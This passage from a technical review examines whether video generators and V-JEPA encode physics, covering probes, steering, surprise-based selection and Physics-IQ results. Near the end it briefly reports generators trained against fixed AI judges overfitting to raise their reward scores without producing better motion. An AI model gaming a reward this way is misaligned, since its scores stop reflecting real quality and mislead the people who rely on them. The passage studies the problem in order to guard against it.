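| Fine-tuned on clips of physical phenomena | 35.6% | 42.0% |

The first row is the clearest comparison because the weights, training data and loss were the same. The number of plausible videos rose from 101 to 137, which chance would not easily explain. The increase after fine-tuning, from 122 to 144, is less certain. It also doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the modified training drew 90% of its examples from the noisiest tenth of the denoising process, which changes how much each noise level contributes to the loss.

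The improvement without retraining suggests that the weights can support better motion than the model usually produces. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that a simulated ball's starting position and speed can be read from generators' internal states, which would fit this interpretation.

The fix is not yet reliable. The researchers chose the value of λ by hand, and without retraining, the best value varied from case to case and objects sometimes moved unstably or failed to persist. They judged the larger Wan model only by examples. The results also don't quite match their claim that the method helps most with solid objects because these move farther. Plausibility rose by 8 percentage points for solids with solids and 7 for fluids with fluids, but the largest increase, 17 points, was for solids with fluids.

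In a further experiment, the researchers let training adjust λ separately for each head and noise level, using the ordinary flow-matching loss, instead of fixing it. λ ended up below 1 in about half of the heads and above 1 in the other half, and physical plausibility didn't noticeably improve. The researchers think that motion makes up so little of what the model has to predict that other information dominated the adjustments. If so, the position encoding creates an obstacle that training with this loss does little to remove. The experiment could also have failed for another reason, such as a poor choice of what to make adjustable.

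### Experiments that could separate the causes

None of these studies varied the data, the loss and the attention mechanism independently. Kang's simulator would make that practical. A researcher could train the same small model in all eight combinations of a narrow or wide range of speeds, a loss with or without a motion term, and a standard or weakened position encoding. Adding detailed backgrounds to the simulated videos would make appearance compete with motion, as it does in real footage. Several training runs for each combination would show how much the results vary by chance.

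The test clips would need small and large balls, short and long paths, and familiar and new speeds. If the loss is the main cause, adding the motion term should help most with small balls, even at familiar speeds. If the training data is the main cause, training on a wider range of speeds should help most at the speeds that the narrow range left out. If the attention mechanism is the main cause, weakening the position encoding should mainly help with balls that travel far. If some improvements appear only when two changes are combined, the causes depend on each other, as the experiment with the adjustable λ suggests.

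A different test, which changes the loss but not the clips, could show why models favour colour over velocity. A model could train directly on the pixels of the same clips of fast blue and slow red balls, with colour errors weighted a hundredth as much as brightness errors. If a slow blue ball then kept its speed and turned red, the preference for colour would come from the loss. If it stayed blue and sped up as before, the cause would more likely lie in the network.

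## Physical information inside models whose videos break physical laws

Wan 2.1's videos improved without retraining, which suggests that a generator's videos may not show everything it has learned. If a generated ball stops short of a row of dominoes, the model may not have estimated the ball's speed from the opening clip, or it may have estimated the speed but failed to use it in the later frames. The video looks the same either way, so researchers distinguish the two cases by examining the model's activations, the numbers its layers calculate while producing the output.

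### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can recover a quantity from the activations. If a layer's activations are h₁ to hₙ, the probe calculates

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

To read a ball's speed, researchers choose the weights w and the constant b that best reproduce the known speeds in a set of training clips, then test the formula on other clips. They do not change the model. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether an event is possible, the sign of the sum gives the answer.

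A successful probe shows that a quantity is readable, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) calls this a main limitation in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, and nothing in the procedure connects the quantity to the model's output. The review describes an experiment with language models in which a property had the same value in every training example. The property was therefore useless for the model's task, but a probe could still learn to read it.

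A flexible probe may also compute much of the physical information itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. One check is to retrain the probe on random labels, because a probe that still does well must be memorizing its examples. Another is to probe a network with random weights, since Belinkov notes that even random activations can contain a lot of readable information.

### Videos run backward through the sampler

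A generator normally produces its activations while making up a video of its own, for which nobody has a ready-made label. Esmati and colleagues instead took existing clips of possible and impossible events and ran the sampling process backward. They started from the clean latent of a clip, used the model's own estimate v of the direction from noise to data, and took small steps the other way:

Zₖ = Zₖ₊₁ − Δt · v(Zₖ₊₁, tₖ₊₁)

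Here Z is the latent and Δt is the step size. After 100 steps, the clip had turned into noise. Generating from that noise restored the clip with minor flaws, so the recorded activations should be close to those the model would produce when generating that video.

The clips came from two test sets. In IntPhys, an object may vanish behind a screen, change shape while hidden, or reappear somewhere its motion could not have taken it. InfLevel includes clips that violate gravity or solidity. The researchers trained a probe for each layer on 60% of the clips and tested it on the rest.

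The probes on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan were right 81.27% of the time when the video was halfway between noise and clean. The figure for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, an encoder trained to predict features of the hidden parts of a video instead of pixels, was 71.36%. Two other generators, CogVideoX and LTX, also beat all four encoders in the comparison. These figures are averages over all layers, which lowers the score of a network that holds the information in only a few of them. Wan's best layer reached 88.9%.

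A linear probe on the compressed clips that enter the transformer was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the transformer constructs the physical information while it removes noise.

The generators lost their lead on IntPhys 2, a harder set with photorealistic scenes and moving cameras, where they scored about the same as the encoders. Every model scored between about 55% and 68%. The result also depended on how closely the reversal followed the model's path. With 20 steps instead of 100, the restored clip was only slightly worse, but Wan's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%.

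To find out which layers influence the generated video, the researchers regenerated 180 possible scenes with Wan, adding noise to one layer at a time. They then reversed each new video and used the probes to score its plausibility. Disturbing the early layers, especially the fourth to sixth of 30, lowered the score most, although plausibility was easiest to read from later layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network.

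Damage to the early layers affects every later layer and could degrade the image as well as the motion, so this result doesn't show that the early layers specialize in physics. The scores also come from the probes, not from human judgments or measured trajectories. Esmati and colleagues describe their evidence as largely correlational. They also did not test whether the generators would have continued these same scenes incorrectly, so the claim that the models encode physical information their videos violate depends on other studies of those videos.

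### Speed, momentum and gravity in simulated clips

Predicting an event takes more information than judging whether it is possible. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) looked for the quantities that prediction requires. They had to know the exact values, so they generated all their videos with a physics simulator, making 200 clips each of a rolling ball, two colliding balls, and a ball thrown under varying gravity.

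The researchers added noise to each clip, gave it to a generator together with the clean first frame, and recorded the activations from a single denoising pass. They compared probes on these activations with probes on the input itself, meaning the noisy latent and the first frame. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The table gives scores with equal amounts of signal and noise. Scores in brackets are for the input, calculated from the published differences.

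| Quantity and where the probe reads it | Wan 2.1 (14B) | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball, at the ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Total momentum of two balls, at the balls | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Gravity, at the ball | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Gravity, averaged over the whole picture | 0.13 (0.06) | 0.23 (−0.07) | 0.17 (0.01) |

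Gravity is the most informative case because a linear probe can recover little of it from the input. A single frame can't show gravity, which determines how the ball's speed changes over time. The transformer has to combine several moments, but a probe can read the result from the ball's location at a single moment. For gravity and speed, probes worked better on the small region around the ball, 1% to 2% of all positions, than on the whole picture. The two balls' total momentum was easier to read from the whole picture.

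The probes also worked on altered scenes, such as ones with a soda can instead of a ball or five balls instead of two, but only after the researchers rescaled the probes' output using ten clips of the new scene. With rescaling, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora. Without it, the median over all three models was 0.16. The activations in Wan and CogVideoX therefore still distinguished faster objects from slower ones in a new scene, but on a different scale.

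Kneifl and colleagues then tested whether the readable information affects the output. They chose 52 starting noises from which the ball would roll left. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they pushed one layer's activations in the probe's direction for rolling right.

| Intervention | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push toward "right": ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
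| Prompt that says the ball rolls right: ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push toward "left": ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push toward "left": ball still clearly rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The first three rows are good evidence that the generators use this direction in their activations. The last row shows that the method is crude. A push toward "left" should have changed these videos very little, but in many of them the tracking program could no longer find a clear leftward roll.

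Rolling left and rolling right are also equally correct, so the experiment shows control over which event happens, not over whether it obeys physics. Attempts to steer other quantities, such as speed or gravity, failed.

### A more flexible probe reverses the ranking

Other evidence puts V-JEPA ahead of generators. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared it with LTX-Video and with VideoMAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. The paper used a linear probe on activations averaged over the whole clip, and an attentive probe, a small network that takes the activations at each position separately and learns which ones to combine.

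A scene in IntPhys 2 counted as correct only if both of its possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones, with a 17% chance of passing by guessing. The second test, MVP, consists of pairs of similar clips, and the probe had to classify both clips in a pair correctly, with a 25% chance of passing by guessing.

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
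|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video (13B) | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

LTX ranked first on MVP and close to first on IntPhys 2 with linear probes, much as in the tests by Esmati and colleagues, but last on both with attentive probes. Both studies used clips from InfLevel, which supplies more than half of the MVP pairs, so the type of probe probably explains more of the disagreement than the choice of clips. Averaging over a clip discards where and when something happened, and much of the encoders' information is apparently tied to particular places and times in the clip.

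With random labels, the attentive probes' scores fell to between 8% and 20%, so the probes were not simply memorizing. Frame order mattered a great deal on MVP, where shuffling the frames lowered LTX's score by 49 points. It mattered less on IntPhys 2, where shuffling did not lower the score of V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of V-JEPA. The IntPhys 2 results are also less certain because they come from only 51 test scenes.

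Punzo and colleagues don't rank the training objectives, because the models also differ in architecture, training data and size. VideoMAE also complicates any simple ranking, because it had the best attentive result on IntPhys 2 even though they describe it as trained to reconstruct pixels.

### Comparing the activations with the model's own estimate

The studies of reversed and simulated videos both compare a generator's activations with its input. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) argues that a claim of hidden knowledge also requires comparing the activations with the model's own estimate of the finished result. A diffusion model's output gives this estimate at every denoising step, and the estimate depends on those same activations. If a probe on the activations beats a crude reading of the estimate, the estimate may still contain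 all of the information in a form that is harder to extract.

Ghorbani tested this on models that generate human body movement from text. These models output joint positions instead of pixels, so a program can calculate the physics of any estimate directly. The table shows R² scores for how well different readings, taken a fifth of the way through denoising, predicted the final motion in a model called MDM. Balance depends on where the moving body's centre of mass is heading relative to the feet.

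| What the prediction uses | Balance | Fall rate of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Value calculated directly from the estimate | 0.784 | 0.152 |
| Linear probe on one layer | 0.850 | 0.374 |
| Tuned readout of the estimate | 0.889 | 0.351 |
| Tuned readout of the layer | 0.863 | 0.427 |
| Tuned readout of both | 0.889 | 0.428 |

A flexible readout of the estimate, tuned with the same care, predicts balance better than the layer does, and adding the layer to it brings no improvement, even though the first two rows suggest that the layer holds more information about balance. To check that the test could have found a gain, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal worth 0.005 in the activations, and the test detected it.

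The fall rate of jumps is an exception. Adding the layer raised R² by 0.08, so this model holds some information that its estimate doesn't yet show. The gain had dropped below 0.02 by 60% of the way through denoising. In a second type of model, the gain was smaller and less reliable from the start.

Models of body movement never process images, so these results may not apply to video generators. Ghorbani proposes making the same comparison in a video generator next.

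The study re-examined one result about video, the chance-level accuracy on compressed clips. Linear probes on Wan 2.1's latents of the IntPhys clips again did little better than guessing. Ghorbani divided the picture into a 4 by 4 grid and measured how much each cell changed from one latent frame to the next, ignoring whether the values rose or fell. A linear probe on these changes picked the physically possible clip in 77.9% of pairs. One likely reason is that a vanishing object can raise the values in one clip and lower them in another, so the signed changes cancel out in a linear probe while their sizes add up.

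The input therefore contains information about plausibility, and the transformer makes it easier to extract. This also suggests that part of the 81.27% may come from impossible events that involve an abrupt local change, which a model could detect without having learned much physics. That probably doesn't explain the whole figure, because when the probe had to judge clips one at a time, as in the test by Esmati and colleagues, the simple measure of change was right only about 62% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 81.27% also covers InfLevel.

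### What denoising rewards

These generators were not trained to judge plausibility or estimate gravity. If training made these quantities readable, the loss must reward some physics, presumably because a model that can work out a ball's speed from several noisy frames can clean up each frame more accurately. That would count against the strongest version of the claim that pixel-level training favours appearance, which is that a generator learns almost nothing about motion. However, neither Esmati and colleagues nor Kneifl and colleagues report probes on an untrained copy of the network, so it is uncertain how much of this readability comes from training.

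The probing results are also compatible with the "reconstruction shortcut", in which a model copies motion from its noisy input. In the noisiest setting that Kneifl and colleagues tested, the input was about 99% noise. A linear probe could not detect the rolling ball's speed or direction in that input, but both could be decoded from the activations of Wan and CogVideoX. The first frame doesn't show which way the ball will roll, and the prompt was empty, so the transformer must have recovered the direction from the roughly 1% of the input that was still video.

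That is impressive denoising, but a model can detect traces of motion in its input very well and still be poor at predicting what should move, and how, when the input contains no such traces.

Similarly, a generator could detect every impossible event and still show the ball stopping short of the dominoes, which is possible but wrong. A plausibility probe classifies an event that has already been shown in full, but to generate the right outcome, the model has to take the ball's speed from the opening clip and apply the correct rule for how long it keeps rolling. Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge that their probes read physical states and don't test whether the model has learned the laws that connect them.

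A more direct test would record a generator's activations while it continues a filmed clip of a moving ball. If the generated ball stops too early but a probe still reads the correct filmed speed from the activations, the model has the information and fails to use it. If the probe reads too low a speed, the error arose earlier, when the model processed the opening clip.

It is still unclear why sampling doesn't make better use of the information. The attention mechanism may fix an object's position too early for later corrections to help. Ordinary sampling also has no step that checks a video for plausibility while it is being generated.

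In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) probed CogVideoX's activations on about 3,600 videos that people had rated for physical common sense. The videos came from seven other generators. The signal was weak, with a plausible video scoring higher than an implausible one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within individual generators, the figure ranged from 53% to 71%.

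Even so, the signal was useful. Tang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the human ratings from the activations, and used it to discard the less promising of four candidates before they were finished. With the smaller version of CogVideoX, this produced videos as physically consistent as those the same network chose from four finished candidates, in 37% less time. The improvement depends on human ratings as well as the generator's own information, because the small network learned from the ratings which activations go with plausible videos.

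## Predicting features instead of pixels

Tang and colleagues needed thousands of human ratings to train a network to pick out promising videos. A model that has learned to predict video could in principle do this without ratings, because its predictions should be worse for events that break physical laws. Researchers often do this with V-JEPA, a model from Meta that predicts learned features of a video instead of its pixels. If a network learns more physics by predicting features than by predicting pixels, pixel-level training may be part of the reason generators get physics wrong.

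### How V-JEPA learns

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the training. Each clip has 16 frames covering about three seconds, and a program hides large blocks of the picture for the whole clip. An encoder turns the visible part into features, which are lists of numbers. A second network, the predictor, uses them to estimate the features of the hidden blocks. A copy of the encoder receives the complete clip and supplies the correct features. The loss, counted over the hidden blocks, is

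loss = | predictor(encoder(visible part)) − copy(complete clip) |

Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor, while the copy's weights are a slow running average of the encoder's. This guards against a useless way of minimizing the loss, in which the encoder and its copy produce the same features for every video and so every prediction is perfect.

Suppose a ball rolls past a fire. The ball's next position is predictable, but the flicker of the flames is not. A model that predicts pixels will make errors on the flicker however well it learns. Predicting features instead might help, because the model can avoid these errors if its encoder learns to leave the flicker out.

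*Predictive Structure*, a project page from the University of Texas at Austin, argues that predicting features instead of pixels forces the network to drop decorative noise and keep positions, contacts and motion. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because it favours whatever is predictable, and the colour of a half-hidden ball is easier to predict than its path after a collision. The encoder can therefore keep a lot of information about appearance and lose some about physics.

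### Prediction errors for impossible events

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on pairs of clips, one of which shows an impossible event. The model received the first few frames and predicted the features of the next ones. The researchers compared these predictions with the features of the actual frames. They called the average difference "surprise", by analogy with experiments that measure how long infants look at impossible events, and counted a pair as correct if the impossible clip had the higher surprise. V-JEPA was not trained on the tests.

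V-JEPA was correct on 98% of pairs in IntPhys and 66% in GRASP, which both use rendered scenes, and on 62% in InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. VideoMAE-v2, which predicts hidden pixels, and the multimodal language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did only slightly better than untrained networks.

The untrained networks are an important control, because a test may contain clues that have nothing to do with physics. Garrido and colleagues compared 20 of them with five training runs of a smaller V-JEPA:

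| Test and property | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys, objects don't vanish | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys, objects keep their shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP, unsupported objects fall | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP, gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP, inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel-lab, objects don't vanish | 72.1% | 52.5% |

They found no significant gain for solidity or collisions, the properties that matter most when a ball hits a row of dominoes. They suspect the low frame rate is the main reason.

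Hiding random patches instead of large blocks during training lowered accuracy on IntPhys by only about 5 points. A model trained on 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. But training only on Something-Something-v2, a collection of short clips of actions such as throwing something, left accuracy close to chance, so whether feature prediction teaches physics depends on the footage.

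None of these controls changed only the prediction target from features to pixels. VideoMAE-v2 also had different training data, so its low score can't be attributed to its objective alone. Punzo and colleagues could read physical information from it with a flexible probe, so the score doesn't show that it lacks such information. The language models had a different test, in which they had to identify the impossible clip. Gemini refused to choose in 10% to 15% of its answers, and these refusals counted as errors.

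The scoring method also affects the result. For each property and model, Garrido and colleagues used the number of opening frames that gave the best accuracy. Pairs are also much easier to judge than single clips. On IntPhys's private test set, the largest V-JEPA misjudged fewer than 0.3% of pairs. When the researchers compared impossible clips with unrelated possible ones, the impossible clip had the lower average prediction error 37% to 39% of the time. Using each clip's highest error instead of its average reduced this to between 19% and 30%, slightly better than people did.

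*Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports that the large version of V-JEPA 2 scored higher than its predecessor on IntPhys (96.9% against 92.2%) but lower on GRASP (53.0% against 67.0%).

### Other causes of a high prediction error

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, challenge the use of prediction error as a measure of physical surprise. They rendered a ball falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted features of the rest. The table shows the average result over 256 versions of the scene:

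| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. V-JEPA 2 therefore appeared to detect the violation over the opening, but on the platform its error was higher for the normal landing than for the violation. With a fixed threshold for calling a clip impossible, accuracy was 80.7% over the opening and 27.1% on the platform, a difference that the overall accuracy of 53.9% would have hidden. The threshold wrongly flagged every clip of a ball landing normally on the platform.

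These results conflict less with those of Garrido and colleagues than they first appear to. V-JEPA did very well on unsupported objects in GRASP, and a ball that stops over an opening is unsupported. A ball that falls through a platform violates solidity, and Garrido and colleagues also found no significant gain for solidity.

Hristov and colleagues also found that changes in appearance affect the error. In simulated clips from Physion++, shifting all the colours throughout a clip lowered the error slightly, although the events were the same. Repeating a single frame raised it on average, even though nothing moved.

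They also trained linear probes on the features of clips from IntPhys 2. The appearance probe had to identify which of four colour and brightness treatments a clip had received, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The physics probe had to tell possible events from impossible ones, so guessing would give 50%.

| Features | Appearance | Possible or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 97.7% | 57.9% |
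| VideoMAE-v2 | 95.3% | 49.2% |
| Simple colour and frame-difference statistics | 79.1% | 50.0% |

V-JEPA 2 clearly retained information about appearance, which makes sense if training removes only what is hard to predict. It scored 8.7 points higher than VideoMAE-v2 on physics, but the training objective may not be the cause. The two models also differ in architecture and other aspects of training, and V-JEPA 2 processed 64 frames together while VideoMAE-v2 processed four separate groups of 16. An event that spans two groups would be harder for VideoMAE-v2 to represent, whatever its objective.

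### Physics in the middle layers

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* locates this information more precisely, using probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. On the original IntPhys, probes on V-JEPA 2's early layers distinguished possible from impossible events little better than chance. Accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers, and declined toward the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, though smaller versions did not do so reliably, so a network trained to predict pixels can also develop this pattern.

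In clips of a single rolling ball, probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but they could read direction only from about the depth where they could also detect impossible events. The paper tested whether the two abilities depend on the same computation by blocking attention between nearby moments in those layers. Accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%.

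But the features that encoded direction and those that distinguished possible from impossible events overlapped no more than they would by chance. So V-JEPA 2 doesn't seem to work like a physics engine, which would calculate an object's motion once and reuse the result for every judgment.

The decline toward the output matters for anyone who uses V-JEPA 2 to judge videos. When the researchers trained new predictors on features from different layers, the middle third of the layers gave the best results on the IntPhys surprise test.

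### Selecting and steering generated videos

V-JEPA produces features rather than pictures, so it can't replace a video generator, but it can help correct one. In *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined V-JEPA 2 with the video generator MAGI-1 and won the Physics-IQ challenge at ICCV. Despite the word "reward" in the title, they did not train either model further. They used V-JEPA 2 only during generation and to choose among the resulting videos. The Physics-IQ score rose from 56.3 to 62.6 with an opening clip as input, and from 30.2 to 36.9 with an image.

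In a longer paper from January 2026, Yuan and colleagues applied the method to more generators. A program moves a window of 16 frames along each generated video. V-JEPA 2 predicts the features of the last eight frames from the first eight, and the program compares them with the features of the generated frames:

surprise = average over all windows of [1 − cos(predicted features, actual features)]

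The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. In selection, the generator produces 16 candidates and the program keeps the one with the lowest surprise. In guidance, the program calculates during denoising which small changes would lower the surprise, and pushes the unfinished video that way. The table shows scores on the original Physics-IQ, with vLDM standing for a diffusion model with 5 billion parameters:

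| Generator and input | Neither | Guidance | Selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1, clip | 55.2 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| MAGI-1, image | 29.8 | 29.8 | 36.6 | 36.3 |
| vLDM, image | 27.8 | 27.9 | 32.9 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2, image | 38.3 | not tested | 44.4 | not tested |
| Sora 2, image | 42.3 | not possible | 46.4 | not possible |

Selection accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Guidance alone produced no measurable improvement, and it added at most 1.7 points when combined with selection. MAGI-1 needed about four and a half minutes per video on eight high-end processors, and guidance made this five times as long. Generating sixteen guided candidates one after another would take almost six hours.

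Physics-IQ scores can rise considerably with little change in visual quality. For MAGI-1 with an opening clip, the VBench image quality score rose from 69.07 to 69.25, and the attractiveness score fell from 47.05 to 46.94.

In a test with text prompts and eight candidate videos, an AI judge found that the share of MAGI-1's videos with consistent physics rose from 25.0% to 33.1%, but the share that matched the prompt fell from 54.4% to 44.8%. V-JEPA 2 doesn't receive the prompt, so the program may select a video in which the requested event never happens. Human raters did not see this decline in prompt matching for MAGI-1.

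### Whether selection improves the physics

Selection can't give a generator new abilities, so if the chosen continuations are more accurate, MAGI-1 could already produce them, but not consistently. The failure of guidance fits this reading, although Yuan and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the estimated video is blurry early in denoising and this may make V-JEPA 2's predictions unreliable.

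The selector has no access to the filmed outcome, so it can't choose a video because it matches that outcome. It could still favour a property that raises the score for other reasons, and stillness is the obvious candidate. Like the two-step videos in Li and Wang's experiment, a generated scene that settles early can score higher on the spatiotemporal measure even if its motion is no better.

The published averages make this a serious possibility. When MAGI-1 was given an image, selection barely changed spatial IoU (from 0.252 to 0.253) but raised spatiotemporal IoU from 0.146 to 0.239. Under the ceilings that Rädsch and colleagues give, spatiotemporal IoU accounts for about 5.8 of the 6.8 points gained. When the model was given an opening clip, it accounts for 2.8 of the 5.1 points, and the two measures of location also improve, which looks more like better motion.

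Yuan and colleagues report six VBench measures but omit the one for the amount of motion, which would help show whether the selector is biased towards still videos. Measures such as flicker and consistency improved slightly, but they also tend to favour videos with little motion. However, Hristov and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's error was higher for frozen clips, so the selector may not be biased towards stillness at all. A direct check would compare the amount of movement in the chosen and rejected candidates, and recalculate the gain using only frames in which the filmed objects move.

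People also compared the corrected videos with ordinary ones, but the result is hard to interpret. For MAGI-1 with an opening clip, they preferred the physics of the corrected version in 54.9% of comparisons, excluding ties. Counting each tie as half a win should bring this closer to 50%, but the paper reports 58.7%, so at least one figure must not match its stated definition. With 198 comparisons, 54.9% could easily be due to chance, but 58.7% probably isn't.

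It is also unclear whether the gain comes from what V-JEPA 2 learned about motion. When MAGI-1 was given an opening clip, selectors based on VideoMAE's pixel error or a vision-language model's ratings changed its score by less than a point, so V-JEPA 2 clearly provides a useful signal that they don't. But the selector that Internò and colleagues built from networks trained only on still images did slightly better than V-JEPA 2 on the same candidates. Comparing features seems to help, but the features need not come from a network trained to predict video.

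Both selectors could misjudge real events that happen abruptly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA 2's surprise also reflects perceptual factors other than physics. Their method failed on liquid overflowing from a bottle and on a balloon bursting when a match touches it. The platform experiment shows how such errors can arise. A selector also chooses between continuations of the same opening, and on average V-JEPA 2 would have chosen the ball that falls through solid matter over the one that lands.

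### Training a generator against an evaluator

Some newer methods use V-JEPA to change the generator itself. *Predictive Structure* uses a fixed V-JEPA 2 to teach an already trained diffusion model how things move, so generation needs no extra steps. *VR-JEPA* (2026) describes PhysVideoGenerator, which predicts V-JEPA features from the noisy latent and feeds them into the generator.

Training a generator against an evaluator can amplify the evaluator's errors, a risk that selection largely avoids. If V-JEPA 2 scores some kind of video too highly, selection can pick that kind only when it is among the candidates, but training can make the generator produce it all the time.

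In *MotionInsight*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an AI judge on human ratings of moving objects. Its scores for physical plausibility had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5.4. They caution that a generator trained against this judge may still overfit to its scoring patterns and earn higher rewards without better motion, because the judge stays fixed while the generator changes. *SHIFT* found a case of this with a different reward, in which the motion score rose while the videos got worse.

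*PhysForce* (2026) trains an interactive video model with a reward based on V-JEPA's prediction error. It counts the error only in regions where something relevant changes, so that a static background can't dominate the reward, and it filters out videos that are static, move too much or have poor picture quality. Both safeguards improved agreement with reference motion, which suggests that the plain prediction error allows such shortcuts.
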